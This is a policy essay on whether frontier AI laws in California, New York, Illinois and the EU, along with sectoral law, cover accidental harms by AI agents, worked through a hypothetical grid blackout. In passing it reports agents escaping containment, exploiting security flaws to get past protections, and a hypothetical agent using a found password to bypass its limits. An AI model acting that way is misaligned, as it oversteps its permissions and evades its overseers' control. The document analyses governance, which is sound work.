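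In markets, agents could react to each other, as the high-speed traders did in 2010. In an April 2025 report on AI in the financial system, the Bank of England warned that firms using similar models might take similar positions and then sell together in a crisis. It also said that trading models could learn to profit from market stress and so act in ways that make it more likely, though that would be closer to misalignment than to error. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, published a report on monitoring AI in finance, which covered firms' dependence on a few suppliers. Both reports are mostly about what could happen.

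An agent can also improvise when something breaks, and Hochstein (2026) thinks this will cause a major incident. Software companies keep engineers on call to deal with faults at any hour. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* responds to a proposal by Boris Tane that agents respond first and wake a person only for problems they cannot solve. Tane has founded a company based on this idea.

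Hochstein expects that some companies will let AI agents fix faults in their systems, and that this will often work. To do so, the agents will need permission to change live systems without asking. One day they will encounter a fault that is too complicated for them, and instead of calling someone, they will try a repair that makes it worse. They may then try several more repairs. The people who eventually step in will have to understand the original fault and everything the agents have changed since, perhaps while the agents are still making changes.

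Knight's staff did much the same thing when they removed the good code from seven servers, so improvised repairs are already dangerous when people make them. Hochstein adds that engineers can usually predict what a colleague will do, and he expects agents to become harder to predict as models improve. His main evidence is an incident in which OpenAI's agents used previously unknown security flaws to get past the company's protections and finish their work. People did not expect the agents to do this, but the incident looks more like misalignment than error.

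Tane's plan depends on an agent knowing when to ask for help, and the confidence tests by Rabanser and colleagues give little reason to expect that it will. A deployer could instead limit the agent to two attempts at a repair, allow only changes that someone can undo, and freeze the agent's permissions when a person takes over. These limits would guard against much of what Hochstein fears, but they would also prevent some repairs that would have worked.

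### Why most errors stay small

The strongest reason to doubt that a small error would become a disaster is that nobody is steering it toward the worst outcome. Someone attacking a power grid would study which lines mattered most, wait for a hot day, disable the alarms and try again if the first attempt failed. An agent that disconnects the wrong line by mistake does so on an ordinary day, and the grid can probably manage without that line. Off-site copies saved PocketOS's data, but an attacker who wanted the data gone would have looked for those too.

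Most important systems also have slack and can be run by hand in some way. Hospitals can go back to paper, and exchanges can stop trading. Companies often have large outages and recover from them. *Incidents in the news*, on Hochstein's blog, lists nine during the run of outages in November 2026. Even the flash crash was mostly over within 36 minutes, and Kirilenko and colleagues thought such events probably have little effect on how well markets do their main job.

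However, the 2003 blackout was one of the largest in North American history, and nobody was seeking the worst outcome then either. The alarm failure, the forgotten trigger and the overgrown trees coincided by chance. Slack can also disappear as companies come to depend on agents. Staff who have not run a system by hand for five years may be unable to do so in an emergency.

Some invented numbers make it easier to see what the disagreement is about:

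disasters per year = risky actions × error rate × share of errors that barriers miss × share of those that spread

Suppose agents take a million actions a year in tightly coupled systems and make a serious error in one of every 10,000, or 100 errors a year. If barriers miss one error in 100, and one in 100 of those spreads into a disaster, there will be about one disaster a century. If barriers instead miss one in ten, there will be about one a decade. If companies also let agents take ten times as many of these actions, there will be about one a year. An attacker would make harm more likely to get past the barriers and spread by choosing the target and the moment. Accidents involve no such choice, but neglected barriers or a fault in a model that many companies use can also raise these odds.

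Nobody has good estimates of those shares for AI agents. The precedents show that errors can cause more than a billion dollars of damage or 50 deaths. They give much less reason to fear an accident that kills many thousands of people, since even the 2003 blackout, which cut power to 50 million people, is estimated to have killed about 90 in New York City.

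## Whether frontier AI laws cover an accident

Suppose a power company gives an agent control over part of its grid. The agent runs on a frontier model from one of the largest developers. It reads the load on each power line from a data feed, and it is allowed to cut supply to a few districts if a line is about to overload.

One evening during a heatwave, the feed freezes, and the agent keeps reading figures that are 40 minutes old. They show a line close to its limit, although demand on it has since fallen. The agent cuts power to two districts to protect the line. The sudden loss of demand makes several power stations shut down, and the blackout spreads across the region and lasts three days. Sixty people die, some because medical equipment stops and others from the heat, and losses reach $2 billion. An engineer was on duty but learned of the cut only afterward.

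This case meets all three conditions for an accident: nobody wanted the harm, the agent was protecting the grid as its deployer had asked, and it acted on a false belief. The harm is also large enough to interest lawmakers who worry about catastrophe. Would any rule for frontier developers have required the developer to assess this danger beforehand or report it afterwards? Other law, such as product liability and the rules for power companies, may also apply, but it works differently.

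### The harm and the cause in California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a frontier AI framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. Nearly all of this concerns "catastrophic risk", so what a developer has to consider depends largely on how the law defines that term. The definition in the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), has two parts.

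One part is the size of the harm. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The 60 deaths are enough to meet this requirement, but the $2 billion cost alone might not be, because much of the cost of a blackout is lost trade, which is not obviously damage to property.

The other part is the cause. The incident must involve a frontier model doing at least one of these things:

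- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The grid agent had nothing to do with weapons. SB 53 does not define "cyberattack", but the word normally means deliberate intrusion or sabotage, and this agent used the access its deployer had given it. The remaining possibilities are the four crimes and the clause on evading control.

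Each of the crimes depends on what the person knew or wanted. In outline, California's criminal law requires the following.

| Crime | Required state of mind | The grid agent |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | Intent to kill, or awareness that an act endangers life and conscious disregard of the danger | Believed that a small, controlled cut would prevent a larger blackout |
| Assault | A deliberate act, knowing facts that make physical force against someone the probable result | Used no force against anyone |
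| Extortion | An aim to obtain something through force or fear | Wanted nothing from anyone |
| Theft | Intent to deprive an owner of property | Took nothing |

The murder row needs care because the agent may well have taken into account that any power cut in a heatwave carries some danger. But grid operators make controlled cuts to prevent worse ones, and a human operator who made one in the honest but mistaken belief that it was needed would not be guilty of murder.

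Involuntary manslaughter, which in California includes killing someone through criminal negligence, fits a fatal mistake much better, but it is not on the list.

SB 53 does not specify how to determine whether a model acted with a particular state of mind. The natural method is to imagine a human operator who had the same information and did the same thing for the same reasons. Someone could instead argue that a model has no state of mind and only its outward conduct matters, in which case any act by an agent that killed someone might count as murder. A court would probably reject that reading, because it would make it pointless for the law to list murder rather than every kind of killing.

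The answer could be different if the agent had written in its reasoning that the figures might be old, that an unnecessary cut could kill people, and that checking would take too long. A human who acted on that reasoning could be guilty of murder, because conscious disregard for life can be enough. But at about the point where the crime clause starts to apply, the event is no longer an accident, because the agent has taken the risk knowingly.

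The clause also requires that there was "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The company could point to the engineer on duty, but a critic could reply that an engineer who learns of an action afterwards is not overseeing it. This dispute does not matter here because there was no listed crime, but it would matter if the agent had knowingly taken the risk.

### Does exceeding permissions count as evading control?

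The clause on evading control is the most likely to cover the accident, because it mentions no crime or state of mind. SB 53 does not define what counts as evading control. A broad reading would include any case where an agent does something its deployer did not want, which would cover most serious accidents.

Whether that reading is plausible depends on what the agent was allowed to do. In the case described, the company had authorised the agent to cut supply, and the agent did so for the permitted purpose, so it is hard to see what control it evaded.

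Now suppose the company had told the agent to ask an engineer before cutting more than 50 megawatts. Using the old figures, the agent calculates that the two districts draw 40 megawatts, when they actually draw 70, and cuts them off without asking. The agent has exceeded its permission, but only because it misjudged the size of the cut while trying to stay within the limit. "Evading" usually means escaping or getting around something, so this too is probably outside the clause.

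A third version is closer. The agent's own account blocks the cut, so it searches the company's files, finds an engineer's password and uses it. This resembles the PocketOS agent's use of a token from an unrelated file. The agent has bypassed a software limit, and a regulator could reasonably call that evading the user's control. The company could still argue that the agent believed the password was there for it to use. But legislators mentioned "deceptive techniques" elsewhere in SB 53 and not in this provision, which suggests that an agent can evade control without trying to deceive anyone.

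The narrow reading of the clause on evading control is better overall. The clause is listed alongside weapons and violent crime, and courts often interpret an unclear item in a list by looking at the items around it. If every harmful mistake counted as evading control, the rest of the list would be mostly redundant.

### Reporting the blackout in California

California may require a developer to report an event even if the developer had no duty to assess the risk beforehand. SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. One kind of incident is harm from a catastrophic risk, to which the same list of causes applies. Another is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". This second kind has no list of causes and no minimum of 50 people, so a single injury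 would be enough.

SB 53 does not define loss of control either. If the power company noticed the mistake and the agent restored supply when told to, nobody lost control of it in the ordinary sense. The case for a report would be much stronger if the agent had kept cutting off districts for 20 minutes while engineers tried to stop it. Even that might not count as loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report*'s much stricter sense. A cautious developer might report the blackout anyway, but it would have a reasonable argument for not reporting it.

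The grid accident involves plenty of harm but lacks the listed conduct. A 2026 case had the opposite problem. OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This looks very much like the listed conduct, but SB 53 mostly requires physical injury or catastrophic harm before an incident is reportable. The state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

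If the accident were covered, the developer would have to describe how it assesses such risks, follow that description and report the incident, with a maximum penalty of $1 million for a violation. Coverage would not make it liable for the 60 deaths. These duties are modest, but they might have led someone to test how the model behaves when its data stops updating.

### How "malfunctions" left the duties

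SB 53's opening findings, which explain why the legislature acted, mention concern about catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", but the word "malfunctions" does not appear in the duties that follow.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 did cover accidents. It would have required large developers to publish their procedures for testing catastrophic risks, including risks from "malfunctions, misuse" and models evading control, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 2025 hearing. The enacted law instead requires developers to describe thresholds for deciding whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". That wording suits weapons knowledge, where a more capable model is more dangerous, but not the grid agent, which failed because it did not detect that its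 data was old.

However, the July draft would probably not have covered the grid case either. It defined catastrophic risk in terms of a "dangerous capability", and its four dangerous capabilities were much like the causes in the enacted law. Developers would have had to test for malfunctions only if they could lead to one of those four, such as a model malfunctioning and launching a cyberattack.

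Several other changes between July and September affected how close the grid case comes to being covered:

| Point | July 2025 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Financial harm | More than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | More than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it |
| Crimes | Extortion, theft, or any serious or violent felony | Murder, assault, extortion or theft |
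| Human involvement | "Limited" intervention | No meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision |
| Reportable loss of control | Causing death, injury or financial damage | Causing death or injury |

The lower victim threshold broadened the law, while the other changes mostly narrowed it. The change to the crimes may matter least for accidents. California's lists of serious and violent felonies name murder and voluntary manslaughter but not involuntary manslaughter. However, they also include some felonies defined by the injury they cause, so a lawyer could have argued that certain negligent killings were covered.

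The committee knew that "malfunction" could mean ordinary error. In September, its second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), described malfunction risks as those that arise when people use a model as intended and it unintentionally causes harm. Its examples included reliability problems, bias and loss of control. The analysis also lists changes legislators made to meet opponents' concerns, such as simpler disclosure requirements and narrower definitions, but not the removal of malfunctions from the testing duty. It is therefore unclear whether anyone made a decision about accidents or the drafters dropped the phrase while shortening the list.

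The finding that survives only weakly supports reading the law to cover the blackout. A court might use it to interpret an unclear phrase, such as evading control, but could not use it to add a fourth cause. The finding also gives AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as its examples. Only loss of control would naturally be called a malfunction, so legislators may well have used "malfunction" mainly in that sense.

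SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It does not require the department to review which causes are included in the definition of catastrophic risk.

### Negligence in SB 1047

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, came closer to covering accidents. The legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from posing an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", and barred them from releasing a model that posed such a risk.

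One kind of critical harm was mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from a model that acted with limited human oversight. The model's conduct also had to be conduct that, in a human, would be a crime requiring "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence". Including gross negligence is important because someone can be grossly negligent without realising there is any danger, so involuntary manslaughter would often qualify.

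Gross negligence means much more than a slip. Whether the agent's error was bad enough would depend on details such as these:

- The feed froze but went on marking its figures with the current time. A careful human operator would have been fooled as well, so there was no negligence.
- The figures carried the correct time, in a column that operators seldom look at. Missing it was careless but probably not criminal.
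- The control system displayed a warning every minute that the data was out of date, and the company had told the agent never to cut supply on old data. If the agent overlooked both, the comparison with a grossly negligent operator would be reasonable.

Under the test, a developer would have had to take care to prevent flagrant errors but not subtle ones, although subtle errors can kill just as many people and are harder for staff to catch. A frozen feed with the wrong time on it may be the more dangerous of these faults because nobody could be blamed for believing it.

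SB 1047 avoided this problem with another clause, which followed the specific kinds of critical harm and covered "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity. An accidental blackout that killed 60 people seems to fit those words, however careful the agent had been. A developer might have replied that the phrase should cover only harms similar in kind to weapons, cyberattacks and crimes, since courts sometimes read catch-all clauses that way. That would have been the weaker argument, because the clause compares harms by severity and does not mention their cause. SB 1047 comes closer to an outcome-based duty than any of the other American texts.

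### New York's RAISE Act before and after its amendment

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), usually called the RAISE Act, used similar language to cover crimes that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence, as long as the model had acted with no meaningful human intervention. It had no catch-all clause.

Its harm threshold was 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages to "rights in money or property". The 60 deaths would not have been enough unless at least 40 other people were seriously injured. The $2 billion loss might have been enough, since a loss of money fits more easily under "rights in money" than under damage to property.

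New York's criminal law uses the term "criminal negligence" where the bill used "gross negligence". A person is criminally negligent if they fail to notice a serious and unjustifiable risk, and the failure is a gross departure from what a reasonable person would have done. Killing someone in this way is criminally negligent homicide. The bill's drafters presumably meant to include that crime. In that case, the blackout could have met the definition if the agent ignored repeated warnings about old data.

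The consequences for the developer would have been heavier than under SB 53. The bill would have barred the developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required it to put appropriate safeguards in place. The bill did limit a developer's responsibility for harm inflicted by "an intervening human actor". The developer might have tried to use this against the power company, which had connected an agent to a live grid with a poor data feed. But that argument is doubtful because the agent cut the power, not the company's employees.

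Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would revise it, and she signed the revision in March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the revision removed the ban on deploying models that create an unreasonable risk and replaced "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk". The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

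The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the revised text, copies California's three causes almost word for word. It drops gross negligence and the crime clause that might have covered a grossly careless agent. The revision also lowered the number of victims required to more than 50, which the grid accident meets, but the accident no longer has a qualifying cause. New York's findings also omit the phrase about malicious uses and malfunctions and refer only to catastrophic risks.

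New York kept some useful powers. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. It could perhaps ask developers to publish more about how their models fail. It would have weaker authority to change the definition of catastrophic risk, which the legislature set in the act.

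The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), advises developers to make sure their staff can distinguish a "technical bug" from a critical safety incident. The advice is sensible given the 72-hour deadline, but a developer might at first classify the grid accident as a bug, since an agent that fails to notice a frozen feed looks much like one. The firm adds that companies that only use or deploy other developers' models are not frontier developers, so the act would place no duty on the power company.

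### Illinois and California's new proposals

Illinois has adopted a similar law, SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026 and which takes effect on the same day as New York's amended act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law's definition of catastrophic risk as "virtually identical" to those of the other two states. The main difference is that Illinois requires large developers to have an independent audit every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor may find that a developer has neglected the risks its framework is supposed to address, but if those risks don't include accidents, the audit gives the developer no new reason to examine accidents.

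California may go further. In September 2026, after a series of incidents with rogue agents, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the recommendations released in November include baseline standards set by the state, independent testing throughout a model's life, wider incident reporting and a power to order an emergency shutdown.

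Whether these proposals would cover the blackout depends on wording that nobody has written yet. A baseline standard could require developers to test how models handle missing or outdated data. Wider reporting could include serious accidents of every kind. But the announcement justifies the proposals by citing models that escaped from testing environments and AI systems that design their own successors, so the drafters may well concentrate on those.

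An emergency shutdown would have done little for the grid. The agent needed only one command to start the blackout, and turning it off afterwards would not have restarted the power stations. A shutdown could even have prolonged the blackout if the company relied on the agent to help restore supply. SB 1047 sensibly addressed this risk by requiring developers to consider whether shutting down a model might disrupt critical infrastructure.

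California also has a new law, SB 813, under which the state will approve independent organisations to assess AI models. These organisations could test for accidents if a developer asked them to, but the law doesn't require developers to have an audit (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

### The European Union

If the power company were in Spain, the relevant law would be the EU's AI Act (2024), which places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a group that includes the most capable models. These developers must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025).

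The code's four compulsory risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The grid accident is not one of these. The code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and links it to behaviour such as deception and resistance to changes in the model's goals. The accident fits that description poorly because the agent was following instructions when it protected the wrong line.

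But the developer also has to look for other systemic risks, and here the code is much broader than the American laws. Its first appendix lists five types of risk to consider: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples include major accidents and risks to critical sectors or infrastructure. A separate part of the appendix lists possible sources of risk, including a model's tendency to invent facts, unreliable performance and access to tools. The grid case is a major accident in critical infrastructure caused by an unreliable model with access to tools, so a developer that reads the appendix can hardly overlook this kind of event.

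Recital 110 of the AI Act, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law, gives major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors as examples of systemic risk. It adds that a model's reliability, autonomy and access to tools influence such risks, and it mentions the capacity to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure. Recitals do not create duties by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles that do.

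A developer may have to consider a risk without having to reduce it. A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the companies that use the model. A developer could argue that much simpler software also makes mistakes with old data, and that one power company's bad feed is a local problem. The counterargument is that companies let an agent run a grid only because the model is so capable, and that the same weakness could affect every company using that model. This counterargument is stronger if several power companies rely on the model.

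The developer first decides whether accidents of this kind are a systemic risk. If it decides they are, it has to analyse them, set a level of risk it considers acceptable and show that the model stays within it. If it decides they are not, the European Commission's AI Office can challenge the decision. The open list therefore gives the Commission grounds to ask about grid accidents, but it does not guarantee that a developer will have tested for them.

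The reporting duty is much simpler. The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to results such as a person's death, serious harm to property, or "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. The definition does not list causes, so an incident counts whether an attacker, a scheming model or a frozen data feed caused it.

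Under the code, a developer must send its first report on a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved. For a death, it has ten days. A three-day blackout is plainly serious, but the developer might argue that it was reversible because the power came back. That could give it eight more days, but it would still have to report because 60 people had died. The report must also examine the root causes, including the inputs that led to the model's output, so in this case it should reveal the frozen feed.

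These duties have applied since August 2025. The AI Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The code's two-day and ten-day reporting periods begin when the developer learns that its model was involved. The power company would see the blackout first and might take weeks to work out that an agent had started it, which could delay the developer's report considerably without anyone breaking the rules.

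### Federal testing in the United States

The US federal government has no equivalent of these duties. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most capable models before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but an October article in Lawfare, a legal publication, called the result a de facto licensing system. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot check whether the testing covers ordinary error.

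Testers with access only to the model could not examine the power company's own data feed. They could still build a simulated grid and freeze its data, which would be a good test of whether the model notices.

The federal government may also weaken the state laws. A presidential order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine regards the New York and California acts as likely targets. If those challenges succeeded, American developers would no longer have the acts' duties, which do not clearly cover accidents, and states would lose the reporting systems they could most easily extend to accidents.

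### The developers' own frameworks

Developers are free to cover accidents in their frontier AI frameworks even where the law does not require it, but the main frameworks have focused on other risks.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked AI capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and self-improvement. It defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The grid accident is far too small to meet that definition, regardless of its cause, so a company could follow the framework perfectly and never consider an event that kills 60 people.

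The February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy comes closest to covering accidents. Besides weapons and automated research, it addresses the risk that a model with extensive access to important systems might sabotage them. An agent running a power grid has such access. But sabotage is deliberate, and a test for hidden bad intentions would not necessarily show whether a well-meaning agent checks how old its data is.

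The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covered misuse for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, as well as the automation of AI research and models that might undermine human control. It left out mistakes, which the company's technical paper on AI safety also set aside.

None of these versions tracked ordinary error as its own category. The companies measure reliability in other ways, since customers want agents that work, and some of that testing probably helps prevent accidents. But a poor result would not trigger any of the frameworks' safeguards, such as holding back a model.

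| Instrument | Harm threshold | Listed causes | Result for the grid case |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Mass casualties, or $500 million for most causes | Weapons; cyberattacks on infrastructure; crimes including those of gross negligence; other harms of similar severity | Probably covered |
| SB 53 (in force) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Weapons; cyberattack or four crimes; evading control | Not covered; a report is possible if staff lost control of the agent |
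| RAISE as first passed | 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damages | Weapons; crimes of intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Covered only if the error was grossly negligent and the financial losses count |
| RAISE as amended (from January 2027) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, with a 72-hour deadline for any report |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Virtually identical to SB 53 | Virtually identical to SB 53 | Probably not covered |
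| EU code, risk assessment | Significant impact on the EU market; no fixed number | Four named risks, plus an open list that includes major accidents | The developer must consider it, but may decide that it is not systemic |
| EU incident reporting | One death is enough | None | The developer must report it |
| US federal testing framework | Not public | Not public | No known duty |
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Not tracked |
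| Anthropic's framework (February 2026) | Catastrophic harm | Weapons; automated research; sabotage | Not tracked |
| Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025) | Severe harm | Misuse; automated AI research; undermining human control | Not tracked |

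## Other law that reaches these accidents

Laws other than frontier AI laws could also apply to the blackout. The power company had duties to keep its grid stable long before it used an agent, and the families of the 60 people who died could try to sue the company or the developer. Existing law therefore does regulate agent accidents, but most of it binds the deployer, and the part that binds the developer applies mainly after the harm.

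### Limits on automated trading

Finance has some of the most detailed rules. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule, which applies to brokers that send orders directly to an exchange or let customers do so. A broker must have controls reasonably designed to block any order that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or that appears to be a mistake. The broker must manage these controls itself.

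Suppose a fund's agent has a limit of $50 million. It misplaces a decimal point and tries to sell $400 million of shares instead of $40 million. The broker's software compares the order with the limit before passing it on, and blocks it. The rule in effect makes this barrier compulsory, and it works equally well against a careless trader, a faulty program or an agent.

The SEC first enforced the market access rule against Knight Capital, the broker that lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million fine in 2013, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million in First Ever Market Access Rule*. The SEC charged, among other things, that Knight had no adequate check immediately before orders reached the market, such as comparing the orders leaving its router with those entered. A broker using an AI agent would need the same check,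 and probably couldn't defend itself by blaming the model. The fine was less than 3% of Knight's loss, so the loss was surely the greater deterrent.

Mondaq's *SEC Settles Charges With Firm For Market Access Rule Violations* describes a later case in which a firm set its limits "so high that it rendered them ineffective". The firm's mistaken orders disrupted markets at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014.

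Even sensible limits do little about an error that many firms share. If the agents of 100 funds misread the same news and each sells $40 million of shares, no fund exceeds a $50 million limit, but together they sell $4 billion, about the size of the sale that preceded the flash crash. Automatic pauses at the exchange are a better safeguard against this.

The European Union regulates trading software more closely. Its 2014 directive on financial markets, MiFID II, and the detailed rules that followed require a firm to test its trading algorithms, limit the size and price of orders, monitor trading in real time and be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. A firm remains fully responsible for any algorithm it buys. These rules would cover an agent that chose the timing or size of orders with little human involvement.

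The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, covers computer failures in finance more generally. Banks and insurers must test their systems, manage the risks from their suppliers and report major incidents. European supervisors can also directly oversee the technology suppliers the sector depends on most. In November 2025 they named the first 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

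### What financial supervisors say about agents

Financial supervisors have mostly treated agents as one more thing that firms must control. FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, warns in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their users intended and make decisions that are hard to trace. It adds that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees.

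In November 2026, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published its expectations for AI agents in financial services. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible even when another company supplies the AI. The firm must show that it understands how much autonomy the system has and what controls the system needs. A technology provider may itself need authorisation if its agent carries out a regulated activity, such as a payment service. A developer that sold a personal finance agent to the public could therefore become a regulated firm, but one that only supplied a model to a bank probably would not.

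The Bank of England is less confident that existing rules are enough. Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, suggested in a June speech that agents could require changes to financial regulation, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that agents responding to similar information could move deposits and investments faster than firms and regulators can react, even if each agent works as intended. The committee also found unresolved questions about liability and compensation when automated transactions go wrong, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

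The same article cites an October survey by the Bank and the FCA. About 80% of firms answering the full survey used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, so supervisors still have some time to decide what rules such agents need.

Financial regulators may need to oversee banks' suppliers as well as the banks themselves. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that developments in frontier AI are deepening connections across the financial system through common technologies and providers. Britain's Critical Third Parties Regime allows direct supervision of important suppliers once the Treasury designates them. In April 2026 the Treasury had not yet designated any, and the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee complained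 about the delay. The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that a minister expected the first decisions by the end of the year.

### Power grids and other infrastructure

American grid reliability standards became compulsory largely because of the 2003 blackout. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes them, and a federal regulator approves them and can impose fines of more than $1 million a day for a violation. Companies that run the transmission network must staff their control rooms with certified operators and assess the state of the system at least every 30 minutes. They must also have a process for checking the quality of their live data and a warning for staff when the alarm software fails.

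These standards apply much more directly to the grid accident than SB 53 does. A company that let an agent act on figures 40 minutes old might well have broken the requirement to check its data, and a regulator could find a violation without asking what the agent knew or whether it had evaded anyone's control. But the standards mostly leave local distribution networks to the states, and they place no duty on the developer of a model that a power company uses.

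CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with other American agencies and partners in six countries. Operational technology means the computer systems that run physical equipment such as pumps and circuit breakers. CISA warns infrastructure owners and operators that models can become less accurate over time and that AI could bypass safety processes. The guidance is voluntary, but after an accident a court might use it to judge what a careful operator would have done.

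The EU's AI Act will impose binding duties for some of these systems. It treats AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The grid agent would probably qualify, because its job was to protect lines from overload. The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, will have to manage risks, keep logs and allow for effective human oversight. The system must also cope as well as possible with faults in its surroundings. A frozen data feed should count as such a fault.

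Under the Act, a company that gives a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties, even if another company developed the model. If the power company bought a general agent and connected it to the grid itself, the power company would have to do the testing. The developer would have to give technical documentation to companies that build on its model, which is much less work than showing that the model can safely run a grid.

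These duties were due to start in August 2026, but a July amendment postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure. For high-risk systems built into products, they start on 2 August 2028, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* says that lawmakers wanted the necessary technical standards to be ready first. That concern is reasonable, but the delay means that a European power company could deploy such an agent now and have no high-risk duties for another year.

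### Negligence and defective products

Someone who suffers a loss can sue for negligence without proving that anybody intended harm. They usually have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of loss that the law compensates.

American judges sometimes describe reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a drifting barge. A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

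cost of precaution < probability of harm × size of harm

Suppose a company could restrict its agent's account for $500. Without the restriction, the agent has a one in 200 chance each year of wrongly deleting customer records worth $200,000. The expected loss is $1,000, so leaving out the restriction is negligent under the formula. If the chance were one in 1,000, the expected loss would be $200, and the company would not be negligent. Courts rarely do this calculation with real numbers, and reliable probabilities are seldom available for agents.

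Proving negligence by a developer is harder. In the payroll case, the employee's vague request and the administrator's account also contributed to the deletion, so the developer could argue that the deployer caused the loss. American courts also often reject negligence claims for financial losses, such as a week without sales, when nobody was injured and no property was damaged.

Some people injured in a blackout cannot recover damages from the power company either. In 1985 New York's highest court rejected a claim against Consolidated Edison by a 77-year-old tenant who had fallen on dark stairs in his building during the 1977 blackout. A jury in a separate case had found the utility grossly negligent, but the court held that it owed the tenant no duty on the stairs because the landlord paid for the electricity there. The court worried that liability to everyone affected by a blackout would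 have no sensible limit. Families of people who died in the grid accident might face the same obstacle and seek damages from the developer instead.

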